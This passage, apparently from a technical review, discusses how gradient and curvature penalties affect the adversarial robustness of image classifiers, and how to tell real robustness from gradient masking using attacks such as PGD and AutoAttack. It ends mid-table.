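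The range also doesn't apply to gradient penalties. Yu and colleagues studied only adversarial training. The largest second derivative is about 0.8 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, far below 4, yet both made the penalty work on a ResNet-50. A gradient penalty depends on φ″ for its training signal, so it may do better with a gentler bend that spreads this signal over more inputs.

### Catastrophic overfitting

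A smooth activation helps training lower the slope of the loss at the image, but an attack moves away from the image, where the first-order estimate of the loss can fail badly. This can happen with one-step adversarial training because it lowers the loss only at the one point that the estimate picks out.

The outcome can be catastrophic overfitting, the same collapse seen in the Swin Transformer trained on FGSM examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) lists results from earlier work by de Jorge and colleagues for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on ImageNet with FGSM. Under 50-step PGD, robust accuracy was 38.21% with a budget of 2/255 and 25.86% with 4/255, but 0.08% with 6/255. Clean accuracy was about 48.5% at both 4/255 and 6/255, so it did not reveal the collapse.

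An artificial loss shows how this can happen. Let t be the distance travelled along the FGSM step, from 0 at the image to ε at the end, and let the loss be

0.1 + 2·sin(πt/ε).

The loss is 0.1 at the image, 2.1 halfway along the step, and 0.1 again at the end. FGSM training uses only the value at the end, so this image counts as solved, although a step of half the length fools the network. The slope at the image is 2π/ε, so the first-order estimate of the loss at the end of the step is 0.1 + 2π, or about 6.4. A gradient penalty would therefore strongly discourage such a bump, which may be why the penalised Swin Transformer did not collapse. The steep slope also fits Mehouachi and Jabari's observation that the input gradient grew on CIFAR-10 as the collapse began.

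They describe the worst perturbation by a condition on the gradient at the attacked image. If the loss is convex around x, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε satisfies

δ = ε · g(x + δ)/‖g(x + δ)‖₂,

where g(x + δ) is the input gradient at x + δ. Starting from δ = 0 and applying the right-hand side once gives the one-step attack. Repeating it converges to the worst perturbation if

2ε · ‖H‖/‖g(x)‖₂ < 1.

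Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and ‖H‖ is the largest curvature in any direction. The condition depends on the ratio of curvature to slope, so lowering the slope alone makes it harder to meet. A small slope doesn't guarantee that the loss is close to its linear estimate, or vice versa.

Mehouachi and Jabari trace catastrophic overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, so when the gradient is concentrated, the FGSM step points in a very different direction. In their runs, the gradient became more concentrated just as robustness collapsed. Timing alone doesn't prove a cause, but adjusting the attack norm to the concentration of each image's gradient also prevented the collapse. On ImageNet at 6/255, robust accuracy was 19.79% with their method, against 16.49% for FGSM with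 a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM.

### GradAlign: a penalty on changes of direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) attacked the same failure in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* with a penalty called GradAlign. They add it to FGSM training:

λ · (1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))),

where η is a random perturbation within the budget and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. One update computes the gradient at x and at x + η, takes the cosine, and differentiates through both gradients to adjust the parameters. That second differentiation is expensive, as in double backpropagation. If the gradient keeps its direction over the whole budget, the penalty is near zero. Mehouachi and Jabari point out that when the gradients at the image and at the end of a one-step ℓ2 attack line up exactly, one step already reaches their fixed point.

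The cosine does not depend on the length of either gradient. A perfectly linear loss has a GradAlign penalty of zero however steep it is, so the FGSM examples have to lower the slope. An ordinary gradient penalty, by contrast, limits the slope at x but leaves the gradient free to change nearby.

### How curvature caps the benefit of a small slope

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how slope and curvature combine. They approximate the loss near x by a quadratic function:

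L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r + ½·rᵀHr.

Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction becomes wrong, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. Along the worst conceivable direction, a perturbation of length s raises the loss by ‖g‖₂·s + (ν/2)·s². Setting this equal to c and solving for s gives a lower bound on the distance to an error:

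distance ≥ (‖g‖₂/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of strongest curvature, as it roughly does in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after fine-tuning on adversarial examples. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

The table evaluates the formula for c = 1, assuming exact alignment.

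| Curvature ν | Distance at slope 1 | Distance at slope 0.5 | Distance as the slope goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.141 |

Halving the slope doubles the distance when there is no curvature, but adds only 4% when the curvature is 100. At that curvature, removing the slope altogether adds only 7%. The distance cannot exceed √(2c/ν), where ν is the curvature, and a gradient penalty can raise this cap only if it also lowers the curvature or widens the gap c. Within this quadratic model, a small slope is enough as long as 2νc is small compared with the squared slope. The penalty itself shrinks the squared slope, so a penalty that works well at first is eventually limited by the cap.

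### CURE: penalising curvature directly

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed that adversarial training flattens the loss as well as lowering it. After they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, one-step FGSM at 4/255 left 61.0% accuracy and 20-step PGD left 56.9%. For the original network, the figures were 38.0% and 0.2%. Extra steps help an attacker only if the gradient changes along the way, so the small gap between the two attacks after fine-tuning is a sign of low curvature.

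To find out whether the low curvature produced the robustness, they trained networks for low curvature without any adversarial examples. They call the method CURE, for curvature regularisation. Penalising every eigenvalue of H would take far too much computation, so CURE looks along a single direction in which curvature tends to be high. An update has five steps:

1. Compute the input gradient g at x.
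2. Set z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂, the FGSM direction scaled to length 1.
3. Compute the input gradient again at x + h·z.
4. Add γ · ‖g(x + h·z) − g(x)‖₂² to the ordinary loss, where γ is the penalty strength.
5. Differentiate the sum with respect to the parameters and update them.

The step size h sets the distance over which the method measures curvature. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its scores have zero curvature at almost every point, and the method detects bending only if the step is long enough to cross kinks. Training raises h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs. The paper gives pixel values as 0 to 255, and on that scale a step of length 1.5 moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.03 of a level. If h applies to images scaled to between 0 and 1, the shift is about 7 levels, close to the test budget of 8. The second reading fits the paper's stated aim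 of measuring the gradient's larger-scale changes.

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" fine-tuned ordinary networks with CURE for 20 epochs and tested them using 20-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
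| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this "comparable" to adversarial training, but that is generous for the ResNet-18, where CURE trails by 7.4 points. On SVHN at 12/255, the gap was 4.6 points. They suggest that effects beyond second order, or poorly chosen values of γ and h, may explain the gap. The scores may also be somewhat too high because they come from PGD rather than AutoAttack. Still, CURE raised robust accuracy from zero to over 36% without training the network on adversarial examples.

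Like double backpropagation, CURE differentiates input gradients with respect to the parameters. If Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues kept the standard ResNet-18 design, which uses ReLU, their result is further evidence that ReLU's kinks hinder this kind of training but don't prevent it.

The experiment does not establish their conclusion that low curvature drives the robustness. A network can shrink the difference between two gradients by making both smaller, which lowers the slope as well as the curvature.

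### Local linearity

Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the failure of the linear estimate itself, without assuming that the error is quadratic. For each image they define

γ(ε, x) = the largest value of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is close to the first-order error ω from the bound with three conditions, but for a single image instead of the whole input space. No perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by more than |g·δ| + γ(ε, x), so they train on

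L(x) + λ·γ(ε, x) + μ·|g·δ*|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear estimate fails most. The second term flattens the bends and the third lowers the slope in the direction that matters most for them.

Each update first takes a few gradient steps to find δ*, much as PGD searches for the highest loss, and then lowers the three terms together. This covers the whole perturbation budget, whereas a gradient penalty covers a single point and CURE covers one short segment. The method is one of the most direct of the indirect penalties, but it saves time over adversarial training only if its inner search needs fewer steps.

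Rocamora and colleagues (2023) avoid the search in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*. They draw two random points within the budget and a random mixing weight α between 0 and 1, and compare the loss at the mixture of the points with the mixture of their losses:

(α·L(x + η₁) + (1 − α)·L(x + η₂) − L(x + α·η₁ + (1 − α)·η₂))².

The curvature penalty is zero for a linear loss. Computing it requires only three values of the loss and no second derivatives. However, random directions can miss curvature along the direction of the attack.

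### Low-curvature networks: slope and curvature apart

To separate the effects of slope and curvature, one needs a way to lower either without the other. Srinivas and colleagues begin with the measure. Multiplying a function by 10 also multiplies its Hessian by 10, although the function is no less linear than before. They therefore divide the curvature by the slope,

C(x) = ‖H‖/(‖g‖₂ + a tiny constant),

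and call the result normalised curvature. It is the same ratio that appears in Mehouachi and Jabari's condition.

Instead of measuring C on the data, they limit it through the design of the network. They prove that a network's normalised curvature is at most a sum over its layers, in which each term multiplies the curvature of one layer by the slopes of the layers up to it. The convolutions are linear and have no curvature, and they hold the slope of these layers at 1. That leaves two sources. One is the activation function, for which they use

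φ(z) = (1/β) · ln((1 + e^(βz))/2).

Its normalised curvature is at most β. As β shrinks, it approaches the straight line z/2, and as β grows, it approaches ReLU. The other source is batch normalisation, where they cap the stretching at an adjustable factor γ. The network learns both numbers in every layer, and the penalty is simply

λ₁ · (sum of all β) + λ₂ · (sum of all ln γ).

The penalty contains no input gradient, so it needs no double backpropagation. An epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for ordinary training, 270 for a gradient penalty, and 500 for CURE or adversarial training. The penalty is only loosely related to the theorem, because it uses sums of slopes instead of products, which grow too fast. The new activation function may be enough on its own, since in a single run it gave a lower normalised curvature (57) than the complete method (69).

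Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and attacked them with ℓ2 PGD.

| Training | Mean slope | Mean normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust at 0.1 | Robust at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
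| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature design removed about three quarters of the normalised curvature but did not lower the slope, and robust accuracy at 0.1 rose by only 2 points. The gradient penalty more than halved the slope and added 23 points, so the slope matters more than the curvature at these budgets.

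Curvature becomes more important once the slope is low. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at a budget of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2, even though the slope went up slightly. The quadratic term grows with the square of the distance, so its share should increase with the budget. The largest budget tested is less than half of the usual 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell from this experiment how much further the benefit would grow.

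In the table, CURE has the same mean slope as the gradient-penalised network and almost exactly the same robust accuracy, although its normalised curvature is higher. As suspected, CURE seems to owe much of its success in this test to the smaller gradients that come with its penalty.

The gradient penalty lowers curvature as a side effect as well, from 271 to 89. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by splitting the Hessian of the loss into two parts. With J for the Jacobian of the class scores z_k, and S for the second derivatives of the function that turns scores into cross-entropy,

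H = JᵀSJ + the sum over classes k of (p_k − y_k)·∇²z_k.

The first part contains the output slope twice, so a smaller J reduces it. The second contains the curvature of the scores themselves, which the low-curvature design limits. Reducing both parts would explain why the two penalties together reached a normalised curvature of 25, which neither achieved alone.

Combining CURE with a gradient penalty had a larger effect. Under a stronger, targeted version of PGD, the combination kept 60.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for CURE alone and 55.2% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy, 74.2%, was the lowest in the comparison. Srinivas and colleagues do not state the attack budget for this test, and they trained their adversarially trained network with only three steps at 0.1, which makes it a modest baseline.

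### Along the path of an attack

On ImageNet, the gradient-penalised Swin Transformer trails the adversarially trained one by 4.5 points at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the source of the gap by measuring both networks on unaltered validation photographs, but found almost no difference.

| Swin Transformer | Mean slope, ‖g‖₂ | Mean curvature, ‖H‖ | Mean normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
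| Ordinary training | 28.7 | About 1,000,000 | About 10,000 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

Individual images vary widely around these averages, but the distributions of normalised curvature also look nearly identical. Although the penalty contains no curvature term, it lowered the curvature at the photographs as much as adversarial training did.

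The penalised and adversarially trained networks differ at points away from the photographs. Rocamora and colleagues' measure samples random points throughout the budget. By this measure, the linear estimate's mean error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ for the penalised network and 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one, compared with 355 × 10⁻⁵ for the ordinary network.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then measured both networks' loss, slope and curvature along the straight line from each of 1,000 photographs to its attacked version, made with five-step PGD. Very close to the photograph, the penalised network has a lower loss than the adversarially trained one. A little further out, its curvature jumps above the other network's, its slope rises faster, and its loss ends up higher. The slope rises considerably along the path in both networks, so neither is close to linear over the whole budget.

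They suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to unaltered images. This would be an unusual kind of overfitting, because the measurements come from validation photographs that the network did not train on. The slope and curvature are small at these new photographs but not at points near them, where the penalty never measures the gradient.

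## Stronger attacks: telling real robustness from hidden gradients

Most attacks used to measure robust accuracy follow the input gradient, which is what a gradient penalty changes. When a penalised network stays correct under attack, harmful perturbations may have become rarer, or they may be as common as before but the gradient no longer leads the attack to them. The second case is called gradient masking, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* credits its original definition to Papernot and colleagues' *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017).

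A small gradient alone does not stop an attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so making every entry a thousand times smaller does not change its steps. PGD does fail if the entries become so small that the computer rounds them to zero, or if following the gradient does not lead to an error within the budget.

### How an attack loses its way

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner sorted masked gradients by their cause in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

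| Form | What goes wrong | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | Some operation in the network has no useful derivative | Substitute a similar smooth operation when computing gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | The network makes random choices, so the gradient changes from run to run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The gradient is too small or too large to compute reliably | Rescale the class scores or use another loss |

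Vanishing gradients are the obvious risk with a gradient penalty. An attack can also fail when the gradient at the image is accurate. In catastrophic overfitting, for example, a one-step attack overshoots a nearby peak in the loss.

An attack can switch ReLU units on or off as it changes the input, which may make ReLU networks prone to shattered gradients. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) measured how often units switch. In a small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed the winning input in 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only their largest input. They then computed gradients with smooth substitutes for both operations. This made FGSM up to 10 points more effective, but it changed accuracy under PGD by less than half a point on all eight networks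 they tested. PGD takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so kinks seem to affect it much less than they affect training with a gradient penalty. However, most of these networks already had low accuracy under PGD, so it could not have fallen much further.

### Defensive distillation

The classic case of vanishing gradients is defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. They train a network with its class scores divided by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. They then train a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and set T back to 1 when using the second network.

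Suppose that T is 20 and that, with two classes, the second network gives the correct one a probability of 0.993. This requires a lead of 5 after the division, so the lead in the raw scores is 100. Setting T back to 1 leaves the decision boundary where it was but lowers the wrong class's probability to e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic then rounds the correct class's probability to 1. The loss gradient is proportional to one minus that probability, so it comes out as exactly 0, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

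An attacker can divide the scores by 20 again and then attack as usual. An attacker can also avoid using the network's gradients by making adversarial examples on a different network and transferring them. Papernot and colleagues themselves reported in 2017 that such examples still fooled distilled networks.

The same failure occurs without any defence. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small CIFAR-10 network without explicit regularisation and found that 6.26% of its predictions survived PGD at 4/255. They then attacked the surviving images using the loss for the second most likely class instead of the correct one, which keeps the loss well away from zero. Accuracy fell to 0.10%. With FGSM, the same change reduced accuracy from 28.7% to 9.9%. Even a few points of apparent robustness may therefore come from confident predictions.

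### SOAR: a penalty that hid its own gradients

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, ran into vanishing gradients with a penalty designed to improve on the first-order ones. They start from the quadratic approximation to the loss, so their penalty covers slope and curvature together. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and an image with d pixel values, it is

((dε² + 1)/2) · ‖M·z‖₂,

where z is a random vector and M is a matrix that combines the Hessian H, the input gradient g and a single 1 in the corner. They approximate the product of H with a random direction by comparing the gradients at two nearby points.

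They added this penalty to the training of CIFAR-10 networks that already classified well. One version computes the penalty at the unaltered image, which they call zero initialisation, and another computes it at a random point within the budget. They designed a third version to fix the failure of the first two. They attacked the networks trained with each version using 20-step PGD at 8/255, first directly and then with adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network.

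| Where SOAR computes the penalty | Mean confidence | Clean accuracy | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the image | 99.99% | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| At a random point | 99.98% | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| After one PGD step | 97.71% | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

The first two networks look almost invulnerable to direct PGD, but adversarial examples transferred from another network reduce their accuracy to below 10%. Transferred examples work this well only if the decision boundary is still close to where ordinary training puts it. In the first network, only 1,043 of the 3,072 gradient entries were nonzero on average.

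Ma and colleagues explain the failure with a two-class linear model, s = w·x. As the probability p of the correct class approaches 1, the slope of the loss vanishes, as it does with a first-order penalty, and so does the curvature, p(1 − p)·‖w‖₂². For given weights, raising p from 0.75 to 0.9999 cuts the slope by a factor of 2,500 and the curvature by a factor of almost 1,900. A network can therefore still lower a gradient penalty by becoming more confident, even when the penalty includes curvature. High confidence alone isn't a clear warning sign, since the ordinary network had a mean confidence of 98.11%. The important difference is that the remaining probability was about 190 times smaller with SOAR.

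To fix this, they add a little noise to the image, take one PGD step within half the budget, and compute both the loss and the penalty at the resulting point, where the network is less confident. The network now loses accuracy under direct attack, as it should, and transferred examples do less damage than direct ones. Almost all of its gradient entries are nonzero.

The remedied network seems far more robust than the same architecture after adversarial training, scoring 56.06% under PGD compared with 42.86%. But the remedy trains the network on attacked images, so SOAR is no longer a pure alternative to adversarial training. Ma and colleagues also found it slower on a larger network, where an epoch took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for ten-step adversarial training.

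### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far.

1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It halves its step size when the loss stops rising, so a badly chosen step size can't make a network look robust.
2. APGD-T repeats the search with a different loss, aiming at the most promising wrong classes one after another.
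3. FAB-T looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. It estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the gap in scores by the size of the difference between the two gradients.
4. Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error. It uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

APGD-T's loss for the correct class y and a target class t is

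−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Take four classes with scores 10, 4, 2 and 0, with the first class correct and the second as the target. The loss is −6/9, or −0.67. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy would vanish. FAB-T's distance estimate is immune to rescaling for the same reason.

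Ma and colleagues ran the four attacks separately at 8/255 on the remedied SOAR network, an adversarially trained network, and a network trained with the first-order penalty ε·‖g‖₁, also computed after one PGD step. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Training | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.57% | 38.99% | 39.68% | 47.84% |
| First-order penalty | 31.15% | 27.56% | 27.92% | 35.92% |
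| SOAR, remedied | 53.40% | 18.25% | 20.22% | 35.94% |

Changing the loss lowers the accuracy of the first two networks by 3 or 4 points and SOAR's by 35, which moves SOAR from first place to last. The remedy had made the gradient nonzero but not reliable. For ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1.74, SOAR's accuracy drops from 51.37% under APGD-CE to 0.97% under APGD-T, while that of adversarial training drops only from 24.61% to 22.00%.

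Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks on the cross-entropy, that some gradient masking may remain, or that the quadratic approximation is too loose at this budget. They argue that SOAR is still not a failed defence because it kept 35.94% accuracy under Square, which needs no gradients. This argument is weak because robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack, so SOAR's cannot exceed 18.25% here. At a budget of 4/255, SOAR does better, with 52.64% under APGD-T, but adversarial training reaches 60.11%.

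*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attack in AutoAttack's sequence contributes. It tested three robust CIFAR-10 networks and one sparse ResNet-18 that relies on obfuscated gradients. The figures show the share of 1,000 images for which AutoAttack had found an adversarial example by the end of each stage, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square |
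|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT (a transformer) | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Sparse ResNet-18 | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

On the three robust networks, FAB-T and Square add at most 0.1 points, although they raise the number of passes through the WideResNet from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two attacks are not worth the computation for networks without obfuscated gradients. An evaluator cannot follow that advice for a new defence, because the test has to establish whether its gradients are informative. On the sparse ResNet-18, Square finds adversarial examples for a further 11% of the images.

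FAB-T adds almost nothing because APGD-T runs before it and has already found nearly all the failures FAB-T would find. Run alone, FAB-T exposed SOAR's weakness almost as well as APGD-T did.

### Do ordinary gradient penalties hide gradients?

Simpler penalties may not fail the way SOAR did. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tested the Jacobian penalty of Jakubovitz and Giryes on CIFAR-10 at three strengths, alongside other defences. Its table reports accuracy at 8/255 and the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and ten-step PGD find. A cosine near 1 means that a single step based on the gradient at the image goes in nearly the same direction as the longer search.

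| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 0.58 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 0.64 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 0.67 |
| CURE | 77.5% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 0.77 |
| PGD adversarial training | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
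| FGSM training, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |

The Jacobian penalty gave little robustness and greatly reduced clean accuracy, but PGD measured that robustness almost correctly. AutoAttack lowered the scores by at most another 3 points, and the paper does not list these networks among those that mask their gradients. The scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images, so 3 points is only about six images. CURE's PGD score was also close to correct, as AutoAttack lowered it by only 2 points.

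The cosine rises with the penalty's strength, so a stronger penalty made the gradient a better guide for an attacker. A low cosine is harder to interpret. The ordinary network has about the same cosine as the collapsed one, although PGD breaks it completely and it has no defence that could hide its gradient. The cosine also uses PGD's result as the reference, so it is a poor test when PGD itself searches in the wrong direction.

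Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, reports that adversarial examples made on gradient-penalised networks transfer better to other networks and are easier for people to interpret. In his experiments with Doshi-Velez, such examples fooled every network they tried. An attack that follows a useless gradient should produce poor examples, so these results are good evidence against gradient masking on the images where the attack succeeds. They are weaker evidence about the images where the attack fails, which are the ones that count towards robust accuracy.

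For the gradient-penalised Swin Transformer that nearly matched adversarial training on ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran a whole series of checks at 4/255:

- PGD with 100 steps left 54% accuracy, only 2.4 points more than AutoAttack's 51.58%.
- An extended AutoAttack, with a further loss and an untargeted boundary attack, raised the attack's success by 0.08 points.
- Doubling the steps of every attack except Square from 100 to 200 raised it by 0.02 points.
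- Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59%, so they did less damage than direct attacks.

These results are very different from SOAR's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.1 points lower than under 50-step PGD for the penalised network and 6.8 points lower for the adversarially trained one, so PGD overstated the robustness of both by about the same amount.

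The one weakness in the checks is that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues rely on AutoAttack for their adaptive attacks, although it was not designed with gradient penalties in mind. AutoAttack does use several losses, which cover the most likely failure, a vanishing cross-entropy gradient.

Ma and colleagues' first-order penalty supports the same conclusion. Even when they computed it at the unaltered image, 20-step PGD cut accuracy to 23.65%. Accuracy on transferred examples was apparently about 69%, although that column seems to be mislabelled. A first-order penalty can vanish when a network becomes very confident, as SOAR can, but that didn't happen here. The evidence so far suggests that plain gradient penalties can mask gradients but usually don't.

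### An order for the checks

Each check below can reveal hidden gradients, but passing one rules out only some of their causes. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it.

1. **Run a gradient-free attack.** With informative gradients, it should find fewer errors than PGD. If it finds more, the gradients are misleading PGD, as with the remedied SOAR network, where Square beat APGD-CE by 17 points. A failed gradient-free attack proves little, because some are weak. SimBA, which changes an image step by step using only the network's scores, left that same network at 68.57%.

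2. **Transfer examples from other networks.** These too should do less damage than direct attacks. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%, and its input gradients became smaller and less stable. Yet examples made on ordinary networks still fooled the new ones. Zou and colleagues describe the effect as disrupted optimisation and acknowledge that the adversarial examples are still there. The 56% is therefore not the network's robust accuracy.

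3. **Change the loss.** A large drop under a loss that ignores the scale of the scores points to a vanishing or unreliable cross-entropy gradient. This check exposed the remedied SOAR network most clearly, after it had passed the transfer test.

4. **Add steps and random starts.** Accuracy should level off. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with weight decay that grew stronger during training. Under five-step PGD it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network without regularisation, but with 100 steps it fell below 0.1%. Its apparent advantage came from stopping the attack early. Levelling off is necessary but not sufficient, since an attack can also settle on the wrong answer. The remedied SOAR network lost less than 2 points when Ma and colleagues went from 20 steps to 1,000, or restarted the attack 50 times.

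5. **Increase the budget.** Accuracy should fall steadily. Once the budget reaches half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* includes a published defence called Adversarial Interpolation, whose accuracy under PGD was 73.5% at 8/255 and still 70.0% at 16/255. AutoAttack cut it to 39.0% at 8/255.

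6. **Design an attack for this defence.** For a gradient penalty, that could mean dividing the scores by a constant, starting away from the image where the penalty flattened the loss, and smoothing any kinks. Lee and Chandrakasan started PGD in a direction of high curvature on their network with growing weight decay. With the same number of gradient computations, this cut its accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%. If a tailored attack finds many more errors than the standard ones, the standard score was too high.

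The budget check is easy to get wrong. Ma and colleagues set ε to the full pixel range but kept 20 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most 40/255 in total. The masked SOAR network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The large budget let the random starting point be almost any image, which probably caused most of the drop, so the low accuracy does not show that PGD could use the network's gradients.

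### What a certificate adds

Every attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower limit. A certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a particular image. Suppose attacks break 400 of 1,000 test images and a verifier proves 350 others safe. Robust accuracy then lies between 35% and 60%, with 250 images undecided. Gradient masking cannot raise the lower limit, because a proof does not depend on whether an attack succeeds.

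A proof of robustness has to be valid and has to cover the network in question. Finlay and Oberman's bounds relied on sampled estimates, and attacks violated one of the bounds. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee, with a small chance of error from sampling, but only for the vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The network could still be fragile without the vote. Formal verification covers the network itself but does not scale to large networks.

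Without a certificate, even a long list of failed attacks leaves most possible alterations untested. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which allows as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images. AutoAttack makes fewer than 10,000 passes through the network per image. Good attacks are selective about which altered images they test, and the clustering of PGD's results in Mądry and colleagues' experiments suggests that they seldom miss much when gradients are informative. But this evidence is only experimental, as is the evidence that the penalised Swin Transformer is robust. Its 51.58% under AutoAttack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and the checks by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues do not provide a lower limit.

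## Measurements of trained models: does the penalised property cause robustness or only accompany it?

Attacking a trained network can show how robust it is, but not why. A gradient penalty shrinks the input gradient, changes its direction and flattens the loss in the same training run. Measurements of trained networks help separate these changes, especially when researchers deliberately alter one of them.

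### How closely vulnerability follows gradient size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted vulnerability against average gradient norm for the small CIFAR-10 networks in their comparison. Networks trained with gradient penalties, one-step or multi-step adversarial training, or the cross-Lipschitz penalty all fell close to a single curve. One can therefore predict a network's vulnerability from its average norm without knowing how it was trained. Across ten networks trained with the ℓ1 penalty, vulnerability to each attack rose almost linearly with the norm, even though some attacks succeeded much more often than others.

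This is strong evidence that gradient size matters for perturbations as small as those tested. It can't show that gradient size is the only cause of the robustness, because these training methods may also lower curvature. The relation between gradient size and robustness may also change during training. In a later experiment on enlarged images, the gradient norm remained a good predictor of how much an attack raised the loss. But the accuracy lost for a given rise in the loss differed between the end of training and the epochs with the lowest test loss.

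Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured six publicly available ImageNet networks on 10,000 validation photographs. They also averaged the input-gradient norm separately over the photographs where a ten-step PGD attack failed and those where it succeeded.

| Network and training | AutoAttack accuracy | Mean ‖g‖₁ | Where PGD failed | Where PGD succeeded |
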